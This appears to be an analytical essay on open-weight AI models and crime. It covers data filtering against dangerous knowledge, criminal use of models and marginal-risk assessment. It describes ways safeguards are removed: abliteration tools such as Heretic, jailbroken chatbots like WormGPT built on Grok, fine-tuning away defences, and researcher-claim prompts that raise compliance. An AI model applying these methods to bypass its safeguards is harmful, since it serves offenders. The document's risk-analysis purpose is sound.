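| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and training against the subject | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage of training against the subject grew with model size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest. That is encouraging, but the amounts of text involved are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly one short novel and 2.09 million is about twenty, and any attacker can find that much medical text.

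These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where fine-tuning on 300 million tokens was not enough to undo a filter. The most likely reason is that the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens a model needed before it could predict the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can improve at this partly by learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions. Their models were also nearly seven times larger and were trained on more than 25 times as much text. So nobody can yet give a single figure for how much fine-tuning a filter withstands.

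It's also uncertain how well filtering works on the biggest models, since Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Two studies, by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering hurt larger models more, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Reversing the filtering took less fine-tuning, as a share of the original training, in Rathi and Radford's larger models but more in Maiwald and colleagues' larger protein models.

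A very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it still knows. These experiments couldn't detect this because the models were too small to do much reasoning. This leaves a large gap in the case for filtering that experiments on small models can't close.

Developers can also steer everything the model learns about a dangerous subject into a small, known part of the weights during training, then delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a single training run then produces both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. This method might also work better than filtering when some documents have been mislabelled. But an attacker with suitable material could still try to teach the reduced model what it lacks, just as they could with a model trained on filtered data.

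### Information that arrives with the question

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but users can still supply the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary.

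An additional defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up, had some success. Filtered models with this defence resisted answering even when given the summary. But circuit breaking is a post-training defence, so an attacker can gradually remove it with further training. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful document.

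How much this matters depends on what the model does with the document. Finding an answer in a paragraph takes little skill, and a criminal who has the paragraph could do it without a model. O'Brien used to make a similar argument. In 2025 he reasoned that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little.

By autumn 2026 he had changed his mind. He noted that although he knows how to code, AI agents that automate his experiments around the clock help him tremendously. Having information is different from being able to use it, and models now help a great deal with using it. An agent that can read fifty papers, compare their methods and explain why an experiment failed is far more useful to a criminal than a model that can only answer multiple-choice questions.

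O'Brien also came to think that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. The paper does report the failures, but he believes it should have focused more on breaking the filter and less on showing what it could do. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, and nobody knows how to build one. He complains that most open-weight developers have barely begun to do even the filtering.

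His later view seems right about capable agents, but filtering still has some use, because a user has to know which documents to look for and judge whether they are any good. Tse and colleagues similarly call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest models in the world. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary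 coding tasks.

It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The cuts lowered its score on this test from 90.5% to 81%, while the older K3 scored 33.3%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a similarly weak result for K3 from government testers.

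Without the cuts, the new training would have added about 57 percentage points to K3's score. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

This is probably partly because Moonshot filtered the training data late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. The filtering therefore could not affect what K3 had already learned in its original training, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the filtered documents. Moonshot's experiment isn't a full test of filtering, and a developer who removed security material from the start might do better.

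The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that a programmer looking for a bug and a hacker looking for a way in do much of the same work. Both read unfamiliar code, guess how it will handle unexpected input and test that guess. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at coding, and much of the ability to hack seems to come with that.

Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. The company did not want its open weights to advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin notes that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. A criminal who cares about those few points can download DeepSeek's model instead.

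AISI has since run the model on three new simulated company networks. Although the developer had tried to make the model worse at hacking, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network, but no open-weight model had reached that level before.

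Nobody appears to have published a test of whether further training would restore the missing ability. Such training would be expensive on a model this large, and an attacker has little reason to bother when the released version already solves four tasks out of five. But security researchers publish widely on software flaws, so suitable training material should be much easier to find than for biological weapons. Moonshot has both versions of the model and could measure how much fine-tuning it takes to close the 9.5-point gap, which would be more useful to other developers than knowing the size of the gap.

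### Which crimes filtering could affect

Filtering works best on knowledge, such as the facts of a scientific field. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this from propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or go along with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer has some chance of finding and removing. A propensity doesn't depend on precise facts, so there is no such set of documents to remove.

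Experiments on toxic text support this distinction. Other researchers had trained models on data without toxic and otherwise harmful material, then taught them to behave safely. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered with one such family of models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt. One possible explanation is that a model needs to see some bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Whatever the reason, removing toxic text from the training data doesn't make a model incapable of toxic behaviour.

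Fraud is especially hard to prevent by filtering training data. A model can write a fake invoice using only general knowledge of what real invoices look like and how businesses write to their customers. To remove that knowledge, a developer would have to remove business letters from the training data, and nobody would want the resulting model. Fraudsters already know the facts specific to fraud, such as which stories victims tend to believe.

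Hacking falls in between. Some of it depends on specialised knowledge, and Moonshot's cuts had a measurable effect. But coding ability is one of the main things customers want from a model, so developers have a strong commercial reason not to filter very hard. Filtering would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention, but a model that is bad at finding flaws would not be useful for this.

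None of these experiments involved image generators. In principle, a developer could leave all sexual images out of the training data. That might stop somebody who uses the original model, but many offenders use modified versions. Filtering would help against them only if it made those modifications much harder, and the results for protein models are not encouraging.

Filtering has the best chance of working in specialised biology and perhaps chemistry, where the relevant documents are fairly few and most customers would never miss them. Some customers would, because filtering also weakens models in neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's medical filter made their models slightly worse at biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's models lost more in biology than in general knowledge. A vaccine researcher might reasonably prefer an unfiltered model, which is a reason to give such people separate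 access. The inconvenience seems worth it because a single successful attack would do so much harm.

Even in biology, filtering mainly hinders novices. An expert needs the model's knowledge less and can collect the missing papers, judge which ones are reliable and put them in the prompt, while a novice doesn't know what to ask for. Novices are the people AI companies were worried about when they added safeguards in 2025, so a filter that hinders only them would still be useful, as long as nobody publishes a copy of the model with the knowledge put back.

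## What criminals are recorded doing with open models

There is fairly good evidence that offenders who make sexual abuse imagery already rely on open models. Fraudsters and hackers use AI too, but the public record rarely shows whether their models were open or closed. The better-documented terrorism cases mostly involve chatbots that companies run. For chemical and biological weapons, the worry about open models still rests on researchers' tests, not known attacks.

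There are only a few ways to find out which model a criminal used. The developer of a closed model has logs of the conversation. When someone runs a model at home, the evidence stays on their computer until police seize it. Offenders also discuss their tools on forums, although they may be boasting or repeating rumours. Image files sometimes contain data about the software that made them.

### Sexual abuse imagery

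The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts search for child sexual abuse imagery and work with companies to remove it. In 2025, they assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). They counted 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before, and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

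*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. These figures cover only images, so they can't be compared with the total of 8,029.

The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that such counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports to them. It also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. Better searching alone probably doesn't explain an increase from 13 videos to 3,443, but the exact growth rate means little because the starting figure is so small.

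AI-generated material is also still a small share of reported online child exploitation. In 2023 the US hotline for such cases received about 36.2 million reports, of which roughly 4,700, or about one in 7,700, involved AI, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. The figure is old, but the IWF still describes AI material as a relatively small share of what it deals with.

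None of these totals separates open models from closed ones. The evidence that offenders prefer open models comes from dark web forums, which IWF analysts monitor. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Offenders on these forums advise each other against cloud-based tools such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the providers could trace them. Some forums ban members who try to use these tools.

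The analysts also found 202 custom models available on one forum in December 2025, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims. Many of the custom models in circulation are LoRA add-ons, which work only when attached to a base model, so the people who make and share them need that model's weights. Finding these custom models is about the strongest evidence of open-model use that can be obtained without seizing a computer.

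This evidence is about people on dark web forums, who care a great deal about anonymity, and other offenders may not. The IWF also describes apps that produce abusive imagery with minimal effort, and chatbots on the ordinary web that simulate abuse. Someone who uses one of these may not know or care whether it runs on an open model. Outsiders can't easily check the IWF's findings, because few organisations have legal permission to view this material.

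The clearest court case involving an open model is *United States v. Anderegg*, in which prosecutors allege that a Wisconsin man used Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of realistic images of minors. According to the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, evidence from his devices showed that he generated them with explicit text prompts.

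*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), by the American child protection group PACT, adds that he had modified the model. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled in his favour on the charge of possessing the images at home. The appeal did not cover the charges of producing and distributing them.

Other offenders used different tools. In October 2024 a British court jailed a man for 18 years after he turned photographs of real children into abuse images and sold them. He used Daz 3D, a program with an AI function, according to PetaPixel's *Man Jailed for 18 Years for Making AI-Generated Child Abuse Images* (2024). The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026) describes a case tried in June 2026, in which data on the defendant's computer showed that he had used an AI image website. The website might have been running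 an open model, but he would still have been using it through someone else's service.

Some sources don't identify the tool. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted* refers only to a "text-to-image program", and Sussex Police didn't name the model used by a man sentenced in December 2025. One of these five cases clearly involved an open-weight model, two involved other kinds of tool, and two could have involved either. Five cases are too few to estimate how often open-weight models are involved, especially since prosecutors have little reason to mention the software if it doesn't affect the charges.

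Police found both men because images had been shared. Instagram reported the Wisconsin man's account for distributing images. Officers linked the Sussex man to an image that somebody had distributed online, according to Sussex Police's *Heathfield man sentenced for creating child sex images using AI* (2025). If either man had kept everything on his own computer, police might never have had a reason to investigate him.

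### Fraud

Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Its *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraudsters using generative AI to tailor messages to victims, impersonate bank staff and police officers, write call-centre scripts and help with code. They also use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims before a human takes over.

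It is much less clear which models they use. Citing industry intelligence, Europol writes that criminals "frequently rely on public, jailbroken LLMs" (large language models). This could mean closed chatbots whose safeguards criminals have bypassed, or open-weight models that anyone can download. Europol calls this reliance a vulnerability for the criminals, which makes more sense if a company can see what they are doing. The phrase therefore probably refers mostly to models that someone else hosts, though Europol's brief wording is weak evidence for this.

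Europol also calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, which people build or adapt to work without the restrictions of commercial products. Criminals can improve such a model by giving it material about their criminal activity. This sounds like fine-tuning an open-weight model, though a seller can also supply the material by attaching documents and instructions to a closed one.

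American figures have the same problem. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to include a section on AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of all reported losses and an average of roughly $40,000 per complaint. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, out of $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in total.

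These are complaints that mention AI, so they depend partly on what victims noticed. A victim might recognise a fake video afterwards, but nobody can reliably tell that a polite, well-written email came from a model. The FBI accepts that the true number could be higher. Some complaints could also be wrong to mention AI, since a person who has lost a lot of money may well blame it for a deception that a human carried out. Victims also have no way of knowing whether the fraudster's model was open or closed.

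There is good evidence that fraudsters use AI, but almost none about how much they use open models. Fraud doesn't require a very capable model, so fraudsters may have no strong preference between a small open model and a free account with a commercial chatbot.

### Criminal chatbots and computer intrusion

Criminals have been selling chatbots to each other since at least 2023, when a seller on a hacking forum began advertising WormGPT. He said it was built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. But a criminal chatbot's name is a poor guide to the model it runs on. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products that were also sold as WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other appeared to be xAI's closed model Grok with added instructions to ignore its rules.

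The best public example of an open model being used in an actual attack is probably LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025. It queried one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models while it was running. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group said LAMEHUG was the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. Analysts could identify the model because its name was in the malware's code.

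Both teams connected the attack to Russian state hackers, so it wasn't an ordinary crime. Use of an open model is hidden only if the criminal runs it privately, but this malware reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service.

Accounts of intrusions with closed models are more detailed. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The company could describe the operation at length because it had the conversations. No equivalent account exists for an intruder who runs GLM or Kimi on a rented server, and it is hard to see who would write one.

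The evidence that does exist is forum discussion. In June 2026, about a week after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, members of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint. Axios quoted him in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* and also saw screenshots of the forums. The methods discussed were prompts, so at least some of the forum members hadn't altered the model's weights.

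This shows interest, and perhaps experiments, but not successful attacks. Baker added that much of the AI-generated malware seen so far wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at the scale they would like. His assessment deserves some weight because he also raised the alarm about the forums. But it dates from June, before Moonshot released the much more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a judgement about what criminals could do with GLM-5.2 may not hold for long.

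Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to commercial ones can now make their own from GLM-5.2. If many do, there may be less public evidence of criminal use as open models become more important. Adverts for criminal chatbots are one of the few things outside researchers can see, and a criminal who builds a private tool doesn't need to advertise it.

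Models stripped of their refusals are becoming easier to get. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by "abliteration", which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, up from about 600 in 2024. The NPR report that gives these figures, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), also describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted help with scam calls and another recommended Heretic, a program that automates abliteration.

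The growth in stripped models shows that more are available, but criminals are only some of their users. Others use them to make pornography or do security research, and Heretic's developer objects on principle to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. The explicitly malicious applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub are closer to evidence of crime, although any one of them may have thousands of users or none.

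### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorists on their services, tracks cases in which people used AI for practical help with a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These numbers are striking, but "linked to" can include people who consulted a chatbot before killing and might have done the same without it. A single attack could account for a large share of the deaths, and the totals don't show how many of the tools were open models.

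Evidence from individual cases points mostly to hosted chatbots. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, discusses a cluster of cases between January 2025 and early 2026. It complains that the relevant data is on platforms' servers and that counterterrorism authorities have no standard way to get it, which suggests the suspects weren't running models on their own computers. In an older case, Jaswant Singh Chail had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" on a commercial app about killing the Queen before police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021.

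According to WYSU, the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI, one stripped of its safeguards, to research an attack on Trump Tower. This is an anonymous person's account of a private conversation with an unnamed model. It shows that the idea of using such models has reached pro-ISIS chat rooms, but not that the answers were any good or that the person meant to act on them.

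The most careful sceptical case comes from Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*. They ask what generative AI lets terrorists do that they couldn't do before in propaganda, recruitment, research on targets and methods of attack. They judge the technology by its capability, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and its actual effect.

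Generative AI is easy to get and makes some work more efficient, especially propaganda and research. But terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and they have the same trouble getting attention online as everyone else, so extra propaganda might not recruit many people. Terrorists have also tended to prefer cheap, reliable technology to advanced technology. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA built bombs using the Memopark, a small mechanical timer meant to remind motorists about parking meters.

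Glazzard and colleagues argue that making and using chemical, biological and radiological weapons still takes a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. The researchers conclude that many of the threats people attribute to AI are hypothetical, and that working on them takes time away from other counterterrorism work.

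This is compatible with Tech Against Terrorism's tracker, which shows that attackers use AI. Glazzard and colleagues expect that, but claim AI rarely enables an attack that couldn't otherwise happen. The tracker's cases would refute this claim only if they showed what attackers got from the model and couldn't have got elsewhere, and a count of deaths doesn't show that.

Their argument is weaker for open models. One reason they offer for terrorists' limited use of AI is that an application might expose them to surveillance. That fear is sensible with a commercial chatbot, but much less so with a model running offline. Terrorists' preference for cheap, adaptable tools doesn't favour closed models either. If fear of surveillance is the main thing holding terrorists back, open models remove much of that reason, but they change much less if the obstacle is laboratory skill or that AI doesn't solve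 terrorists' problems.

Even researchers who take the danger very seriously treat a major attack as something still to come. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues in October 2026, examines how developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions. Its two scenarios are hypothetical, which suggests that no real case was available.

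### Why the record undercounts open models

A company that runs a closed model can search its logs for criminal use, ban the user and publish a report, so the reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are mainly about misuse of their own products. No company has logs for a model running on a criminal's own machine, so criminal use there usually comes to light only after an arrest, a seizure or a revealing forum post.

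Suppose investigators have identified the model in 100 cases of misuse, and 10 of the models were open. If misuse of open and closed models is equally likely to come to light, open models account for about 10% of all misuse. But if misuse of a closed model is ten times as likely to come to light, each recorded open case represents ten times as many real cases as each recorded closed one. The true ratio of open to closed cases is then 100 to 90, so open models account for about 53% of all misuse.

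In general, if r is the recorded share of open models, and k is how many times more likely misuse of a closed model is to come to light, the true share is

rk / (rk + 1 − r)

| How much likelier closed misuse is to come to light (k) | True share if 1% of recorded cases are open | True share if 10% of recorded cases are open |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% | 10% |
| 3 times | 3% | 25% |
| 10 times | 9% | 53% |
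| 30 times | 23% | 77% |

Nobody knows k, and it probably differs a lot between crimes. It may be fairly low for abuse imagery that offenders share, because a platform or hotline can find the image whatever tool made it. It must be very high for a plot that somebody researches with a model on a private computer and then abandons, because there is no chatbot company that might notice the conversation.

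Even if no recorded case involved an open model, that would not show that criminals rarely use them. Suppose 30 recorded cases all involved closed models. Open models could still account for up to about 10% of the cases that come to light, because at that share, 30 closed-model cases in a row would happen about one time in twenty. If closed-model cases are 10 times as likely to come to light as open-model cases, open models could account for about half of all cases. This is why people can draw opposite conclusions from the absence of known attacks with Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

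The same uncertainty also undermines the claim that criminals use open models everywhere. A missing record is not evidence of a hidden crime, and anyone arguing for a high k has to justify choosing 30 rather than 3. Many criminals are also careless or lazy, and hosted models are convenient. The man with the AI image website used somebody else's service, and so did the hackers behind LAMEHUG, although they could have run the same model privately.

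The observation problem makes the use of an open model much harder to detect than the crime itself. Victims of fraud complain to the police, and companies notice when somebody encrypts their files. If a criminal group used an open model to break into thousands of companies, the break-ins would be visible even if nobody could say how the group had done it. A successful biological attack would be even more visible. The absence of a known attack of that kind is therefore good evidence that none has succeeded, but poor evidence about how many people have asked a model with its safeguards removed for help.

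Running a model locally leaves evidence on the suspect's devices rather than on a company's server, and police can get it once they have some other reason to search. The Wisconsin case is unusually clear because investigators found the prompts on the defendant's devices.

Police could count the model files on seized computers, just as they count other seized equipment. In October 2025, according to Europol, police seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards when they broke up a Latvian network that rented out phone numbers to fraudsters. If police routinely recorded which models they found and published the totals, researchers could compare those totals with the companies' reports and start to estimate k. This wouldn't settle the matter, because people who get caught are not typical of those who don't, but it would be much better than quoting forum posts.

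### Which crimes depend on open models

A crime depends on open models if offenders would lose something important without them. Abuse imagery is one such crime. Offenders on the forums that the IWF monitors train and exchange custom models, which they can build only from a base model whose weights they hold. A closed service could refuse to make such images and report anyone who tried. Without open models, some offenders would move to other tools, as several of the court cases suggest, but they would lose much of their privacy and much of their ability to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

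Fraudsters almost certainly don't need a private model. They have many hosted models to choose from, and nothing in the FBI's or Europol's figures suggests otherwise.

Intrusion is harder to judge because the record lags far behind the technology. British police first heard of the Sussex man in October 2024, and the court sentenced him 14 months later. The Wisconsin man's case was still in the courts more than two years after his arrest. If hackers began using Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026, the first trials might be in 2028. For now, most evidence that open models can carry out serious attacks comes from AISI and other testers. The evidence that criminals are using them this way consists mainly of forum talk, a few criminal chatbots and one piece of state-run malware.

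The public record contains no attack in which a terrorist used an open model to make a chemical or biological weapon, though researchers have shown that models stripped of their safeguards will answer questions about dangerous biology.

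## How much an open model adds to what criminals already have

The best reply to the pessimistic case is that a model stripped of its safeguards does extra harm only if it lets criminals do something they couldn't have done about as easily without it, and that it usually doesn't. This reply accepts most of the pessimistic premises, including that released copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled and that users can skip its filters and remove its refusals.

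The reasons an open model may add little vary with the crime. A search engine finds much of the information a model would give. Hackers had software that looks for security flaws long before capable language models existed. People who want a chatbot's help can often trick one that a company runs, and thousands of copies of older open models with their safeguards removed are already in circulation. If one developer holds back, a competitor will probably publish something as good within months. The hardest parts of many crimes require things a model doesn't supply, such as laboratory skill or a way to move stolen money. Meanwhile, holding a model back has definite drawbacks. Hospitals lose a model they could have run without sending patients' records to anyone, and security teams lose a tool for checking their own software.

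### Marginal risk in six steps

This is an argument about marginal risk, which can be written as a difference:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

A model used in a thousand crimes would still have zero marginal risk if all of them would have happened without it and done the same damage.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities and nonprofits, but a few worked at companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

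1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against distributing abuse imagery.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model adds little if it repeats what is on Wikipedia, or writes scam emails that existing filters catch as easily as human ones. It adds more if it makes a new kind of harm possible or produces more cases than the police can handle.
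5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, possibly with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed two threats and reached opposite conclusions about them. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Keeping the models closed wouldn't obviously have helped, because a company can't easily tell whether a customer looking for flaws means to fix them.

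They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 of them. But people could fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the fine-tuned model, others needed little skill to use it. Many of these generators ran on a phone or laptop.

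Both verdicts date from February 2024. In the one on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They covered only finding flaws, and thought writing malware needed a separate analysis.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, so those six hadn't established whether open models increase risk. Much of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. A developer can publish a model that nobody has tested properly if critics must show that the release adds harm, but not if the developer must show that it doesn't. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with such baselines, so it matters a lot who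 has that burden.

The procedure isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Two assessments before release

In 2025, OpenAI applied this kind of reasoning to versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned as an attacker might. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training one version for biology and another for hacking.

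The researchers compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with existing open-weight models. The altered versions did worse than o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields. The comparison with open-weight models found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but didn't substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, which meant accepting a possible small increase in marginal risk.

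Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a similar assessment of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. Neither was among the world's most capable models, so the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* focused on whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company had three kinds of evidence.

- Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to use that knowledge in realistic settings, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Both models did about as well or badly as other open-weight models.
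- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for instance, looked at hacking and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed.
- Researchers fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions also remained comparable to existing open-weight models on the dangerous tasks.

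Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and published the weights. Besides comparing Inkling's abilities with those of rival models, the company considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make an existing harmful ability easier to use. This was worth checking because a model that is no more capable than its rivals can still reach many more people.

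Both companies did more than most developers do, but each was assessing a product it wanted to release. Their assessments also compared models with one another, which can show where Inkling ranks but not how much open models as a group have added to what criminals had before open models existed.

### The choice of baseline

How much an open model appears to add depends heavily on what a developer compares it with. Suppose experts score, from 0 to 100, how much dangerous help a person can get from various sources, and a new open model scores 55. The scores in the table are invented.

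| Compared with | Score | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 35 |
| The best closed model with its safeguards on | 30 | 25 |
| The best open model already available | 50 | 5 |
| The best closed model with its safeguards off | 70 | −15 |

The most misleading comparison is with a closed model whose safeguards are off, because criminals normally can't use one. Government testers sensibly switch the safeguards off to find out what a closed model is capable of. But an open model that does worse than that closed model may still add a lot to what criminals can already get.

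For a developer deciding whether to release one model, the best open model already available is probably the right baseline, since nobody can recall it. A government choosing a rule for all developers has to consider what criminals could do without open models, so web search and closed models with safeguards are more relevant baselines for it. A single release can add very little to what criminals already have even if open releases together add a lot.

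Web search is the baseline people mention most often. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so those results are of limited use now. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks attackers' use of AI, made a newer comparison in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

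The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Graders assessed nearly 2,500 answers to questions about 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. The questions came in three versions, in which the user admitted a harmful purpose, gave no purpose or claimed to be a researcher. Software set the baseline by running equivalent web searches and compiling what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The graders then judged how much more the model had provided.

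Around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once, and nine gave accurate and usable content. Claiming to be a researcher raised the share of requests that models complied with from 17% to 42%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat what anyone can find on the web.

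The pilot's results are weaker evidence against open models in particular. The safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and China's MiniMax was close behind. If many closed chatbots also give terrorists useful answers, an open model adds less. The clearest effect of open weights was in two models whose refusals somebody had removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

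The pilot's design probably makes its estimates too low in some ways and too high in others. Each model answered only about 90 questions, and the testers didn't ask follow-up questions or try to get around refusals, so a persistent user would get more. But a person planning an attack can search for weeks, so a short search sets the baseline too low. A single bad answer was also enough to count a model among the 15. Most importantly, the graders judged text and did not test whether a novice with these answers would get any further than a novice with a browser. A trial could measure that by giving two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task and letting only one group use a model.

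### Small additions that accumulate

A further problem with comparing each model to the best open model already available is that each release raises the baseline for the next, even if every developer makes the comparison honestly. If ten developers in turn release models that each raise the risk by 5% over its previous level, and everyone accepts a 5% increase, then every model passes but the total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

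| Increase per release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 49% |
| 5% | 28% | 63% | 165% |
| 10% | 61% | 159% | 573% |

Developers would also have trouble noticing steps of this size. If the best existing model succeeds in 50 of 400 attempts at a hacking task, a model that is 5% better should succeed in 52 or 53, but chance alone typically changes such a count by six or seven. A developer who ran this test would reasonably report that the new model was in line with existing ones.

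One careless developer can also raise the baseline against which everyone else's releases are judged. One of Thinking Machines' reasons for releasing Inkling was that defenders already faced models at least as strong. That was true, and it will be true of a much more dangerous model once another company releases one.

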